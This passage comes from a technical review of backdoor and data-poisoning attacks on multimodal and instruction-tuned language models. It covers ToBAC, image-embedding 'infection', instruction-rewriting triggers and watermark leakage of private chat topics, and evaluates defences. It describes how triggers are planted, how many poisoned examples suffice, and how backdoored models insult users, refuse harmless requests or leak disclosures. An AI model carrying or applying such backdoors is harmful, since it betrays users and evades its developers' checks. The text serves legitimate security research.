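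The joint rate alone doesn't show whether the picture causes the text. A better check is to compare how often the message appears with and without the target in the picture. Both rates follow from the published figures:

$$P(\text{text} \mid \text{target}) = \frac{\text{joint}}{\text{picture}}, \qquad P(\text{text} \mid \text{no target}) = \frac{\text{text} - \text{joint}}{1 - \text{picture}}.$$

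For "proud" on Janus-Pro, the flag appeared in 91.0% of pictures, and both the flag and the message appeared in 90.3% of cases, so the message followed 99.2% (90.3/91.0) of the pictures with a flag. On Liquid, the figures were 58.8% and 48.4%, so the message followed 82.3% of the pictures with a flag. The table gives the same calculation for all six data-poisoning experiments.

| Model and target | Target in picture | Message in text | Both | Message when target found | Message when target not found |
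|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid, flag | 58.8% | 79.2% | 48.4% | 82.3% | 74.8% |
| Liquid, anarchy symbol | 59.4% | 94.8% | 57.2% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Liquid, pear logo | 32.8% | 69.6% | 28.3% | 86.3% | 61.5% |
| Janus-Pro, flag | 91.0% | 98.9% | 90.3% | 99.2% | 95.6% |
| Janus-Pro, anarchy symbol | 78.9% | 99.8% | 78.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Janus-Pro, pear logo | 21.7% | 32.4% | 20.3% | 93.5% | 15.5% |

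The last column complicates the account in which the trigger word produces a picture and the picture then triggers the message. On Janus-Pro, the message followed 95.6% of the pictures in which the classifier found no flag, almost as often as when it found one. Braun and colleagues suggest that a partial or faint version of the target, too weak for the classifier to detect, is often enough to trigger the message. That is plausible, but the trigger word is still in the context and might also contribute directly. The pear logo on Janus-Pro is the clearest evidence for the chain, since the message appeared six times as often when the logo was in the picture.

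Braun and colleagues tested whether a picture alone can activate the backdoor by giving a poisoned Janus-Pro 300 new pictures of the anarchy symbol, some from the web and some AI-generated, without the trigger word. The model wrote the attacker's message for 84% of them. A user can therefore activate this backdoor with either the word or an uploaded picture, although the uploaded picture corrupts only the model's text, while the word also corrupts the picture it generates.

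They also tried connecting the trigger word directly to the message. They kept the pairs that teach the model to draw the flag but replaced the picture-to-message pairs with pairs of a triggered prompt and the message. The joint ASR fell from 90.3% to 22.73% on Janus-Pro and from 48.4% to 14.77% on Liquid. They attribute the drop to the whole picture the model draws between reading the word and writing the text, which weakens the word's influence. In Liquid, that picture takes up 1,024 image tokens.

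This shows that the picture-to-message pairs matter, but the comparison somewhat disadvantages the direct link, because the model learned that link from examples with no picture in between and then had to use it after drawing one. Training on complete sequences of prompt, picture and message would show how much of the gap comes from this mismatch.

Another variant paired the message with arbitrary pictures instead of pictures of the target. Its joint ASR on Janus-Pro was 58.8%, but the attack also appeared on 13.3% of prompts without the trigger, compared with none in the standard version. With model poisoning, this variant scored higher than the standard version on Janus-Pro, 42.1% to 35.0%, but the attack appeared on 20.9% of prompts without the trigger. A backdoor that activates this often without its trigger is much easier for users to notice.

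### Whether the attack needs a shared vocabulary

The highest joint rate came from Janus-Pro, whose vocabulary is less unified than Liquid's. *Janus-Pro* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that represents input pictures as continuous features from an encoder called SigLIP. To generate pictures, the model uses a codebook of 16,384 entries and a separate output layer that predicts only image codes, whereas Liquid predicts words and image codes from a single list. The 300 uploaded pictures would therefore have entered Janus-Pro through SigLIP, so they activated the backdoor without using any image tokens.

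A fully shared vocabulary doesn't guarantee that an attack will succeed either. Braun and colleagues also attacked Anole, a model based on Chameleon that generates text and images in one sequence. Data poisoning gave a joint ASR of 15.4% for the flag and only 0.8% for the anarchy symbol. Part of the reason is that Anole draws both badly. Even when a prompt named the flag, the unmodified model drew it only 18.2% of the time.

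Model poisoning on Anole failed in a different way. The flag appeared in 16.2% of pictures and the message in 16.4% of texts, but both appeared together only 2.81% of the time. If the two were independent, they would coincide about 2.7% of the time (0.162 × 0.164), so the model had learned both behaviours but hardly any connection between them.

The results show that ToBAC can work without a shared vocabulary. It seems to depend more on having one network that can base its text on an image it has just generated. The results can't show whether a shared vocabulary helps or hurts the attack, because there are only three models and they differ in many other ways.

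In *The Poisoned Conversation*, a second study by the same group, Braun and colleagues attacked BAGEL and OmniGen2, which produce pictures by diffusion and have no image tokens. If the user had mentioned something private earlier in a chat, such as a pregnancy or depression, a later picture of something unrelated carried a hidden watermark. The user sees an ordinary picture, but an attacker who finds it online can check for the watermark. The watermark reveals that a particular subject came up but contains none of the conversation.

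The attacker detected an average of 70.0% of disclosures across 13 kinds and the two models, while wrongly flagging 1% of pictures from other chats. On OmniGen2, it detected 100% of disclosures of depression, even with three unrelated exchanges between the remark and the request for a picture. The tests also used phrasings absent from the training data, including indirect ones such as a mention of a due date.

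Even with a 1% false positive rate, an attacker can wrongly flag many pictures. Suppose an attacker scans 10,000 pictures, and 200 of them come from chats in which the user mentioned a pregnancy. At the average detection rate, the attacker would correctly flag 140 pictures and wrongly flag 98, so about two in five flagged pictures would come from chats that didn't mention a pregnancy.

Braun and colleagues also checked how much the unmodified models leak. A classifier could do little better than chance at telling from BAGEL's pictures whether the earlier chat had been sensitive. OmniGen2 leaked more, and its pictures sometimes showed visible signs of an earlier conversation about pregnancy. The hidden signal, however, comes from the backdoor, which requires control of the model's weights.

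The attackers changed only the parts of the two models that generate images. Scores on a test of questions about pictures did not change, so a user who tested only image understanding would find nothing wrong. The private remark affects the picture because the image generator uses the conversation as context. A model can therefore pass a trigger's effect from text to images without a shared vocabulary.

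### Training on pairs in both directions

The way ToBAC poisons data suggests a defence. A developer can use a prompt and picture pair to teach the model to draw the picture from the prompt, or reverse the pair to teach it to describe the picture with the prompt. Developers of unified models differ in how often they reverse pairs. Wu and colleagues reversed 20% of their text-to-image pairs for Liquid, while Braun and colleagues report that Chameleon's developers used both directions equally.

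Braun and colleagues trained Liquid on poisoned data with each pair reversed half the time. The joint ASR fell from 57.2% to 2.4% for the anarchy symbol, from 48.4% to 0% for the flag, and from 28.3% to 7.8% for the pear logo. Generated pictures scored slightly worse on a standard quality measure, and accuracy on questions about pictures stayed about the same.

The proposed explanation for the effect is a conflict between the poisoned pairs. One kind of pair teaches the model to follow a picture of the anarchy symbol with the attacker's message. The other kind, when reversed, teaches it to follow the same picture with the harmless-looking prompt that contains the trigger word. Learning two different texts for one picture weakens the picture's connection to the message. Reversal also halves the number of times the model sees each poisoned pair in the direction the attacker wants.

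This explanation is reasonable but may be incomplete. With two equally common texts for a picture, the message would probably appear about half as often, but the drop was much larger. The published results for this defence give only the joint rate, which would also fall if the model stopped drawing the target. Separate rates for pictures and text would show which part of the attack failed.

Braun and colleagues note that the defence breaks the connection between the picture and the text but does not remove backdoors that affect only one of them. A model could still draw a logo whenever the trigger word appears. The defence also does not prevent model poisoning, because the attacker runs the training and has no reason to reverse the pairs. They tested it only on Liquid, against an attacker who had not adapted the poisoned data to the defence. It is still attractive for a developer who trains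 on scraped data, because it needs no knowledge of the trigger and no extra data.

### How much of the 2023 proposal ToBAC achieves

ToBAC easily meets the requirement that the trigger can be placed in the input, since users may type the word by chance. That one trigger corrupts two kinds of output. However, the attacker knows the task in advance, and the poisoned data train the model for the case where someone asks for a picture and then gets text about it. The published tests measure the trigger word only in requests for pictures, so they don't show what "proud" would do in a film review that the model has to classify, or in a question about an uploaded photograph.

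ToBAC's targets are also specific to the task. A logo in a picture and a link in the accompanying text suit a chatbot conversation, so ToBAC does not require one target that does harm in every task.

The main tests don't include a user fine-tuning the model on clean data. Braun and colleagues planted the backdoor by training small added components, about 1% of all the weights, and expect that training the whole model would make it at least as vulnerable. That expectation concerns how easily a model learns a backdoor, not whether the backdoor would survive later training by someone else.

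ToBAC gives good evidence of Δ<sub>*T*</sub>, the measure from the previous section, for one task *T*, drawing a picture and writing about it. The unattacked model's rate is zero on this task, so the joint ASR is the effect of the backdoor. For other tasks, Δ<sub>*T*</sub> is unknown. Liquid would be a good model for measuring it because it also answers text questions and describes uploaded pictures. Researchers could add the trigger word to these tasks and compare the existing poisoned model's results with those of a clean copy. That would at least show whether, before anyone fine-tunes the model, the backdoor spreads to tasks that the attacker did not train it for.

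## Triggers in the shared embedding space

Most multimodal language models map text tokens and pictures to vectors of the same length in a shared embedding space, then process them together in a Transformer. If a backdoor responds to the vector of a trigger word, a picture that produces nearly the same vector might activate it through this space without containing the word.

In *Under the Skin*, Wang, Yang and colleagues describe an attack they call "backdoor infection," in which an altered picture activates a text backdoor without any change to the weights. This would help an attacker who can upload a photograph to a captioning app but can't change the question the developers have fixed.

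### From a trigger word to a picture

Like PandaGPT, the attacked models have an encoder and a connector, which together turn a picture into a series of vectors, roughly one per patch. The language model processes these in the same sequence as the word vectors.

Suppose a text backdoor makes the model insult the user whenever a certain company's name appears in the prompt. Let *e* be the vector of that name, *E* the encoder, *C* the connector, *x* a picture and δ a small change to its pixels. The attacker looks for a change that gives some position *i* in the picture the vector of the name:

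$$C(E(x+\delta))_i = e.$$

For this to work, three things must be true:

- The language model treats a vector the same way whether it came from a word or a picture.
- The backdoor responds to the content of the vector, wherever it stands in the input.
- Some picture produces the vector, and the attacker can find that picture.

Wang, Yang and colleagues combine the first two into the hypothesis that, in a model that uses self-attention, the backdoor activates if the trigger's vector appears anywhere in the input. They then prove that some image trigger works exactly as well as the text trigger. The proof assumes that the encoder and connector are invertible, so one could run them backwards from *e* to an image.

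They concede that this is usually impossible in practice, so they search for the picture instead. The search adjusts the pixels step by step to bring the picture's vectors closer to *e*. Each step requires gradients only through the encoder and connector, which are much smaller than the language model.

### The experiments

Wang, Yang and colleagues tested 13 models from the LLaVA, InternVL, Qwen-VL and Gemma families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They used four target behaviours (refusing harmless requests, insulting the user, complying with harmful requests, and calling every film review negative) and four text triggers (a made-up word, a company's name, a set of several words, and a two-word phrase). For every pairing of behaviour and trigger, they trained a separate copy of each model on 200 clean prompts and their triggered versions, with no images. They excluded 26 of the resulting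 208 backdoored models from the analysis because these gave empty or non-English answers or showed the target behaviour even without a trigger.

One set of tests paired plain black or white pictures with prompts like those used in training. Another paired photographs with the request "Describe the image". In both, the researchers appear to have put the trigger's vector directly into the sequence of image vectors, usually in 10% of the positions, without looking for a picture that would produce it. These tests therefore show how the language model reacts to a trigger vector among the image vectors. Only a separate efficiency test shows whether an attacker can make a picture that produces the trigger vector.

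The effect varied widely between models. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL refused 2.0% of harmless requests when given a black picture and 97.5% when the picture contained vectors of the made-up word. The same change raised refusals by a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA only from 3.5% to 4.0%.

### The Relative Improvement score

To summarise the results, Wang, Yang and colleagues compare the image trigger with the text trigger. Let *A*<sub>0</sub> be the attack success rate with no trigger, *A*<sub>text</sub> the rate with the text trigger and *A*<sub>img</sub> the rate with the trigger in the picture. The Relative Improvement (ReI) score is

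$$\mathrm{ReI} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{A_{\text{img}}-A_0}{A_{\text{text}}-A_0} & \text{if } A_{\text{img}} \ge A_0,\\[2ex] \dfrac{A_{\text{img}}-A_0}{A_0} & \text{if } A_{\text{img}} < A_0. \end{cases}$$

In an invented example, the target behaviour appears 10% of the time without a trigger, 90% with the text trigger and 50% with the image trigger, so the score is 40/80, or 0.5. If the image trigger instead lowers the rate to 5%, the score is −5/80, or about −0.06. If the text trigger reaches only 20% and the image trigger reaches 40%, the score is 30/10, or 3, although this image trigger works less often than the one that scored 0.5.

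The paper's headline claim is that infection can raise attack success by up to 330%. That figure matches the results for one backdoor in the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, where the image trigger worked on 80.0% of photographs and the text trigger on 18.5%. The same text trigger worked 96.5% of the time when the input had no picture, so most of the apparent gain comes from the text trigger failing more often when a photograph is present.

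Most of the ReI scores are positive, but a positive score only means that the image trigger raised the rate by some amount, so the raw rates are more useful. The published rates for photographs cover refusals and insults, across 104 combinations of model, behaviour and trigger. In 57 of these, the text trigger worked at least 90% of the time and the behaviour appeared on at most 10% of inputs without a trigger, so the backdoor worked and the image trigger had plenty of room to raise the rate. Putting the trigger in the picture activated the backdoor at least half the time in 24 of these 57 combinations, and less than 10% of the time in 26.

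The effect is real but unreliable. In many of the other 47 combinations, ordinary photographs set off the behaviour without any image trigger. The largest InternVL3 model refused or insulted the user on every unaltered photograph in six of its eight combinations.

### Whether the model treats words and pictures alike

In self-attention, the model multiplies each vector by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It compares each query with the keys of other positions to decide how much of their values to mix in. *CASA* (Böhle, Royer et al., 2025) describes inserting image vectors into the text sequence as the dominant design, and notes that this design applies the same matrices to words and pictures. A word's vector would therefore get the same query, key and value if it were put in a picture's place, apart from any adjustment for position.

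There is also some evidence that models reuse parts of their language processing for pictures. *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?* (2026) reports that text-only and vision-language models share more than half of their most active neurons in multi-step inference. A picture could therefore plausibly activate a backdoor learned from text, although the study did not involve backdoors.

Self-attention can still treat image and text vectors differently. Gemma 3 lets image vectors attend to both earlier and later image vectors, while text vectors attend only to earlier ones. In *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs*, Kim, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) gave image vectors their own query, key and value matrices. Together with two other changes, this let a 3-billion-parameter model beat a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 on several vision benchmarks. In their design,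 a trigger word's vector placed in an image position would pass through different matrices from those used during text poisoning.

The infection experiments give mixed support to the idea that the trigger's vector is enough to activate the backdoor wherever it appears. Replacing one of a photograph's vectors with the trigger's made the smaller Gemma 3 refuse to describe the photograph 99% of the time. In the LLaVA built on the language model Mistral, the refusal rate was 56% with one trigger vector and 99.5% with five. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA built on Vicuna, another language model, even 20 vectors had no effect. Adding more trigger vectors could also weaken the attack. In the smallest InternVL3, the rate of insults fell from 68.5% to 4.5% when the share of replaced vectors rose from 10% to 30%.

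The clearest evidence against a literal reading of the hypothesis comes from inputs with the trigger in both the prompt and the picture. The Mistral-based LLaVA refused every time when the two-word phrase was only in the prompt, but 3% of the time when it was also in the picture. The text trigger was still there, so the backdoor should have activated. The repeated vectors in the picture may have pushed the model into some other kind of answer, but whatever the cause, the model's response depends on the rest of the input as well as the trigger.

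### Whether position matters

Wang, Yang and colleagues base the claim about position on text triggers, which they say work anywhere in the prompt. However, they trained three of the four triggers at random positions, which teaches the model to ignore position, and always put the fourth, a two-word phrase, at the start of the prompt. The table breaks down the 57 useful combinations by trigger.

| Text trigger | Position in training prompts | Combinations | Average success from the picture |
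|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up word | random | 13 | 76% |
| Company's name | random | 9 | 48% |
| Several words | random | 17 | 33% |
| Two-word phrase | start | 18 | 19% |

The phrase with a fixed position transferred worst, as expected if position matters. But the trigger made of several words also transferred poorly despite its random positions, so the number of words may matter more. A backdoor that responds to a combination of words might need several vectors in the right arrangement. Training the made-up word only at the start of prompts, and then putting it in pictures, would separate the effect of position from that of the number of words. The averages being compared also come from somewhat different sets of models.

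### Whether the attacker can find the picture

Ordinary pictures produce vectors that are far from any word vector. Kim and colleagues trained a LLaVA model and compared its image vectors with every word vector by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. For most image patches, the nearest word had a similarity of only about 0.1 and was often a meaningless string. By the language model's last layer, the vectors did correspond to sensible words, such as "tail" and "belly" for parts of a cat, so the model seems to translate pictures into words gradually.

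Other work broadly agrees. According to *Process then Retrieve* (2026), image vectors are already rich in meaning when they enter the language model, whereas words acquire their meaning layer by layer. It cites earlier research in which image vectors at the input looked more like text vectors from late layers than from early ones. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) reports that image vectors are partly aligned with the word vectors at the input, which is more favourable to the attack but still far from the alignment it needs.

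In some models, an optimiser can move an embedding a long way. In the connector attack on PandaGPT, Wang, Bai and colleagues moved pictures towards a target made from text, raising the average cosine similarity from 0.466 to 0.964. But PandaGPT also passes text through an encoder and the connector, so the connector could produce the target. In LLaVA, words bypass the connector, which may be unable to produce their vectors at all.

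In fact, an exact match is almost always impossible for some connectors. Wang, Bai and colleagues describe one from LLaVA-1.5 that turns 1,024 numbers per patch into 4,096. Its possible outputs form a surface of at most 1,024 dimensions in a space of 4,096, much as a sheet of paper fills almost none of a room. A given word vector will almost never lie exactly on that surface. If the connector were linear and the word vector pointed in a random direction, the best possible cosine similarity would be about

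$$\sqrt{1024/4096} = 0.5.$$

Real connectors are usually non-linear, and training may bring their outputs closer to some word vectors, so 0.5 is only a rough guide. Still, a connector of this shape can't be inverted for an arbitrary word vector, so the proof doesn't apply to it.

Invertibility can fail even when the input and output have the same size. In *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) studied which parts of a network can produce every possible output. Blocks that normalise their input and add the original back at the end almost always can. Simple two-layer networks with common activation functions, which often serve as connectors, are not guaranteed to. Jiang and Haghtalab also point out that an input that produces a given output may exist but take too long to find. Images are further limited because pixel values have a fixed range.

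The attacker may not need an exact match, so the question has to be settled by experiment. Wang, Yang and colleagues tested eight backdoored models with 100 photographs each. Their search ran for up to 500 steps per photograph, and they checked along the way whether the model showed the target behaviour. They compared this search with a generic one that computes gradients through the whole model and does not use the known trigger. The table shows these results alongside the rates for the same backdoors when the trigger's vector was inserted directly into the image sequence.

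| Model and behaviour | Success with vector inserted directly | Photographs solved by infection search | Photographs solved by generic search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, insult | 100% | none | none |
| Gemma 3 4B, refusal | 100% | 4 of 100 | none |
| InternVL3 1B, insult | 68.5% | 48 of 100 | 71 of 100 |
| InternVL3 2B, refusal | 89.5% | 83 of 100 | 24 of 100 |
| InternVL3 8B, refusal | 65.0% | 4 of 100 | none |
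| LLaVA-1.6 Mistral 7B, insult | 100% | none | none |
| LLaVA-1.6 Vicuna 7B, insult | 79.0% | none | none |
| LLaVA-1.6 Vicuna 13B, refusal | 83.0% | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

The infection search succeeded on five of the eight models, but on two of those five it worked for only 4 photographs out of 100. The generic search succeeded on three models. With failures counted as zero, the infection search solved an average of 30 photographs per model and the generic search solved 24.

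The infection search greatly reduces computation for large models. Each step took about 30% less computation for the smallest InternVL3 and 95% less for the largest LLaVA, so the search can try more pictures with the same amount of computation.

Finding the picture is the weak point. The inserted vector worked at least 65% of the time on all eight models, but the search for a picture failed or nearly failed on five of them. For refusals by Gemma 3, success fell from 100% with the inserted vector to 4% with an actual picture.

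Some of the successes also don't show that the backdoor was necessary. The largest LLaVA already refused 16% of ordinary photographs, and the generic search solved all 100 without using the trigger. Running the same search on a clean model would show how much the backdoor contributed. *Under the Skin* compares its altered pictures with unaltered ones and with the text trigger. Inserting the vector of an unrelated word would also help check that the effect depends on the trigger.

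### What the attacker must have

Infection requires an existing backdoor, its text trigger, and the model's weights. Whoever planted the backdoor would have the trigger and the published model's weights, but an outsider would first have to discover the trigger.

The attack can survive a user's private fine-tuning, because the search computes each change to the picture using only the encoder, the connector and the trigger's word vector. If fine-tuning leaves these three unchanged, a picture prepared on the published model will produce the same vectors in the user's copy. The attack would still fail if fine-tuning removed the backdoor from the language model.

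The altered picture must also still work after the service processes it. In the connector experiments, JPEG compression at ordinary quality reduced the success rate of altered pictures to zero. When Wang, Bai and colleagues included the compression in their search, the success rate returned to 93.0%, so compression is a weak defence against an attacker who expects it.

Going from a picture trigger to a text trigger would be harder, because an optimiser can change pixels by tiny amounts but a sentence is made of whole words. When Wang, Bai and colleagues tested text inputs, they altered the encoded vectors rather than the words, so their high success rates for text don't mean that an attacker could get the same effect by typing a sentence.

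### Keeping text and pictures apart

Wang, Yang and colleagues suggest cross-attention as a defence. This design keeps image vectors out of the text sequence. Extra layers, normally with their own weight matrices, pass information from the picture to the text instead. A word's vector that comes from the picture would then reach the model by a different path from the same word in a prompt.

The test used one model, the 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. With photographs, replacing between 10% and 90% of the image vectors with trigger vectors did not activate the backdoor in any of eight combinations of behaviour and trigger. The text trigger itself worked well in only four of the eight, which weakens this result. The results with black pictures add some support. Across all 16 combinations, inserting the trigger changed the rate of the target behaviour by at most 3.5 percentage points.

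These tests used trigger vectors taken from text, so they don't rule out an image that steers a cross-attention model in some other way. Wang, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that attackers might adapt by targeting the attention layers.

The defence lowers accuracy. When Böhle and colleagues trained both designs from the same language model on the same data, cross-attention scored 1.5% lower on average. The gap was larger on charts, where it scored 75.9 against 80.0. Accuracy fell further when they converted an existing model, Qwen2.5-VL, to cross-attention. The converted model lost 6.8% on average, and its score on infographics fell from 77.1 to 57.4, although they trained only the new layers and part of the image encoder.

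On the other hand, cross-attention saves memory. In a simulated video stream, it needed about a fifth of the memory of the usual design and handled more than five times as many frames per second. A developer who works with video might choose it for that reason alone.

It isn't clear whether cross-attention protects Llama 3.2 through its separate sequence or its separate weights. Böhle and colleagues also built a version of cross-attention that shares its matrices with the text layers, with only a small loss of accuracy. If separate weights protect the model, that version might be vulnerable, while the design by Kim and colleagues, which keeps a single sequence but gives pictures their own matrices, might resist infection and improve accuracy. Running the infection tests on both designs would settle this, and would take little compute compared with training a new model.

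## Task instructions as the trigger channel

Yuan and colleagues also suggested putting the trigger in the task instruction. Every OFA task has an instruction, even when the only other input is a photograph. Instructions don't depend on the input they accompany, so the same wording can go with a film review or a holiday picture. Developers train models to follow instructions closely, which probably makes it easier to attach a behaviour to an instruction.

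There is some evidence that a trigger independent of the input helps a backdoor generalize. *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes experiments in which backdoors carried over to new data better when the trigger was not tied to a particular subject area.

### Rewriting the instruction

The original experiments used only text. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Instructions as Backdoors*, worked mainly with FLAN-T5, a family of Google language models already trained to follow instructions. They poisoned four datasets used to classify film reviews by sentiment (SST-2), forum posts by whether they are hate speech, tweets by emotion, and questions by type (TREC). In each dataset they altered 1% of the training examples, which came to between 32 and 77. They changed only the instruction, and only in examples that already had the target label, so a person checking the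 data would find no wrong labels.

The strongest attack used an instruction written by ChatGPT, which was shown six examples with the wrong labels and asked what instruction could have led to them. For film reviews, it wrote an instruction to read the reviews and give an honest opinion. Models trained on the poisoned data gave the target label to 95.36% of inputs from other classes, averaged over the four datasets. The best attack that altered the inputs themselves, *BITE*, reached 45.97%. Both attacks barely affected accuracy on clean data.

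This comparison changes both the place of the trigger and its wording. Some of the other results compare similar triggers in different places:

| Type of trigger | In the input | Inserted into the instruction | Whole instruction replaced or rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 17.1% | 22.8% | not tested |
| Fixed sentence | 21.2% | 35.6% | 65.6% |
| Biblical style | 17.3% | not tested | 88.1% |
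| Unusual sentence structure | 45.9% | not tested | 85.8% |

Moving the rare words or the fixed sentence into the instruction added only 6 and 14 points, while replacing or rewriting the whole instruction added at least 40. Even replacing it with an irrelevant question about applying for a PhD reached 80.4%. Most of the advantage seems to come from removing the normal instruction. An inserted word leaves that instruction in place, and the model has learned from thousands of clean examples to answer it properly, whereas it has only seen the replacement with one answer.

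Xu and colleagues do not report how often a clean model gives the target label under the rewritten instructions. The request for an honest opinion doesn't contain the words "positive" or "negative", so even a clean model might answer it differently from the usual question. The change in wording is unlikely to explain a success rate of 99.31% on negative film reviews, but without that measurement the exact effect of the backdoor is uncertain.

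The attacker's target can be generated text instead of a class label. A poisoned 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 produced, 92.8 to 95.8% of the time, hostile sentences that the attacker had chosen. It reproduced the start of a meaningless string of characters about as often.

### Two kinds of transfer

The paper reports two results as transfer, and they have very different implications for a universal attack.

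In "instruction transfer", the attacker writes an instruction for film reviews and reuses it to poison the other three datasets. On all three, the reused instruction worked better than the best attack on the inputs. The attacker doesn't have to write a new instruction for each task, but still has to poison every dataset and so must know the tasks in advance.

"Poison transfer" is closer to what Yuan and colleagues wanted. Xu and colleagues poisoned a model on one dataset and report high success rates when they tested it, without further training, on 15 others. These datasets covered six kinds of task, including deciding whether one sentence follows from another, working out what a pronoun refers to, and sorting news by topic.

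An attack counted as successful if the model produced the target label from the original dataset, whatever labels the new task used. How to interpret the score depends on whether that label is also a possible answer to the new task. If the target is "yes" and the new task asks whether one sentence follows from another, examples whose correct answer is "yes" inflate the score. The stated scoring rule includes no step for excluding them.

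This problem disappears if the old label is not a possible answer to the new task. A model that answers "abbreviation" when asked for the topic of a news story has almost certainly done so because of the backdoor. However, software can easily reject this answer. OFA would not produce it at all when it restricts the decoder to the allowed labels, and the experiment doesn't show which label it would output instead. The transfer therefore shows that a backdoor can disrupt an unfamiliar task, but not that the attacker can choose a plausible wrong answer.

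The trigger may also have replaced the instruction for the new task. If so, a clean model would probably do badly too, because it would receive a request about film reviews together with a news story. A fairer test would add the trigger phrase to the real instruction and compare the poisoned model with a clean copy.

### Further training, human feedback and examples

Xu and colleagues also took a model poisoned on one dataset and trained it further on clean data from each of the other datasets. The table shows the attack success rate on the originally poisoned dataset.

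| Poisoned on | Before further training | After SST-2 | After hate speech | After tweets | After TREC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 99.31% | – | 78.90% | 97.77% | 98.46% |
| Hate speech | 100.00% | 97.53% | – | 97.01% | 100.00% |
| Tweets | 88.49% | 73.89% | 80.34% | – | 84.70% |
| TREC | 100.00% | 100.00% | 98.44% | 99.80% | – |

They conclude that further training can't easily remove the backdoor. The attack's success rate fell by 3 points or less in eight of the twelve cases, but it fell by 20 points for SST-2 after training on hate speech data. The clean data never included the poisoned instruction, so nothing in it contradicted what the model had learned.

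The 2023 proposal concerns attacks on the user's new task, but the success rate here is measured on the old task. A backdoor could still work perfectly on film reviews and have no effect in the application the user built.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people prefer, made the attack on the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 less effective. So did adding correctly labelled examples to the prompt, two for each possible label.

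| Model | SST-2 | Hate speech | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 96.5% | 83.3% | 84.4% |
| Base model, with examples | 48.6% | 64.3% | 33.6% |
| RLHF model | 76.3% | 45.6% | 72.2% |
| RLHF model, with examples | 42.2% | 28.5% | 10.4% |

The RLHF result shows that a model that has already been through RLHF is harder to poison. It doesn't show that RLHF would remove an existing backdoor, because the researchers poisoned the model after RLHF. The examples probably help by clarifying the task, which the rewritten instruction may have left unclear. Even with both protections, the attack's success rate on film reviews is still high, at 42.2%.

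ONION, a filter that removes words that make a text less natural, lowered the success rate of the ChatGPT-written instructions by at most 3.5 points, probably because no single word in them stands out as unnatural.

### Does the trigger have to be an instruction?

In *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024) dispute that ChatGPT-written instructions work better than other triggers. They left the instruction unchanged and added the phrase "tell me seriously" to the end of film reviews. With correct labels throughout, the attack succeeded on 99.23% of negative SST-2 reviews, compared with 9.87% for a model fine-tuned without poisoning. This success rate is as high as the rewritten instruction's on the same dataset.

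Raghuram and colleagues poisoned 181 examples, or 5% of the positive reviews, and trained for up to ten passes over the data. Xu and colleagues poisoned 69 and trained for three. With single-word triggers, Raghuram and colleagues needed a poisoning rate of 4 to 5% for moderate to high success. So a rewritten instruction may still be the better choice for an attacker who can alter very few examples, while a plain phrase is enough for one who can alter more. If the attacker can also change labels, 20 examples are enough for a phrase at the end of the review to succeed every time on four review datasets.

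The phrase also sits right before the fixed question "Is this review positive or negative?", so "tell me seriously" reads like part of the question. Other positions were less effective, with the attack succeeding 93.21% of the time when the phrase was at the start of the review and 63.82% when it was at a random point. When the researchers moved the random insertions to the nearest sentence boundary, the success rate rose to 97.37%. The trigger seems to need to be separate from the surrounding sentence, as an instruction normally is.

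The backdoor also worked on full-length film reviews from IMDB, restaurant reviews from Yelp and product reviews from Amazon, although the poisoned data contained only short film reviews. Since the task and labels were the same in all of them, these success rates are easier to interpret than those on the 15 datasets. They show transfer to new subject matter, though not to new tasks. Raghuram and colleagues then fine-tuned the poisoned model on clean Yelp reviews:

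| Test data | Never poisoned | Poisoned | After 20,000 clean reviews | After 100,000 clean reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 9.87% | 99.23% | 86.40% | 52.85% |
| IMDB | 6.67% | 72.94% | 13.16% | 9.33% |
| Yelp | 2.97% | 84.97% | 11.05% | 4.96% |
| Amazon | 3.70% | 77.47% | 12.78% | 7.63% |

After fine-tuning on the smaller clean dataset, the backdoor still largely worked on the data used to plant it, which agrees with the earlier study, but most of its transfer to other data disappeared. The researchers suggest that the model had learned the phrase together with other words common in SST-2, and that fine-tuning removed the effect of the phrase alone. For a universal attack, transfer matters more than performance on the original data, because the attacker doesn't have the user's data when planting the backdoor. The model in this table has only 80 million parameters, although the researchers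 observed similar effects in one about ten times larger.

### When example pictures give the instruction

Abad and colleagues attacked vision transformers that take a pair of example pictures instead of a written instruction. The trigger, a green square, goes in the user's new picture. In the version of the attack aimed at a single task, whether the backdoor takes effect also depends on the example pair, even though the pair doesn't contain the trigger.

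The attack is selective for some tasks. When the model was poisoned on brightening dark photographs, the trigger reduced a measure of similarity to the correct picture from 0.80 to 0.51 but left the score for segmentation, which divides a picture into labelled regions, unchanged at 0.49. Poisoning on segmentation was less selective. The trigger reduced the segmentation score to 0.05, but it also reduced the score for outlining a single object, a task the model had never trained on, from 0.73 to 0.02.

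Abad and colleagues used this spillover to build their task-agnostic version, poisoning two tasks one after the other. They tried six ordered pairs. Three reduced the score on the unseen task, outlining a single object, to zero, and the other three left it between 0.72 and 0.76. All three successful pairs included segmentation, which closely resembles the unseen task. One of them also lowered the model's segmentation score on clean pictures by about a quarter. Reaching an unseen task therefore seems to require poisoning a similar one, and the attacker in the 2023 proposal doesn't know which tasks would be similar.

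Because the output is a picture, Abad and colleagues measure the loss of quality and suggest counting a loss above 30% as a successful attack. They based the threshold on a separate test in which they blended green into photographs. When enough green had been added to reduce similarity to the original by about 30%, a classifier's accuracy had dropped from 72.63% to about 50%. The result reported as 13 times worse is for estimating distances in a scene, where the average relative error rose from 0.08 to 1.17. They compare the poisoned model on triggered pictures with the original model on clean pictures, so the score includes any harm the green square does apart from the poisoning, which could be substantial because the square covers a tenth of the picture.

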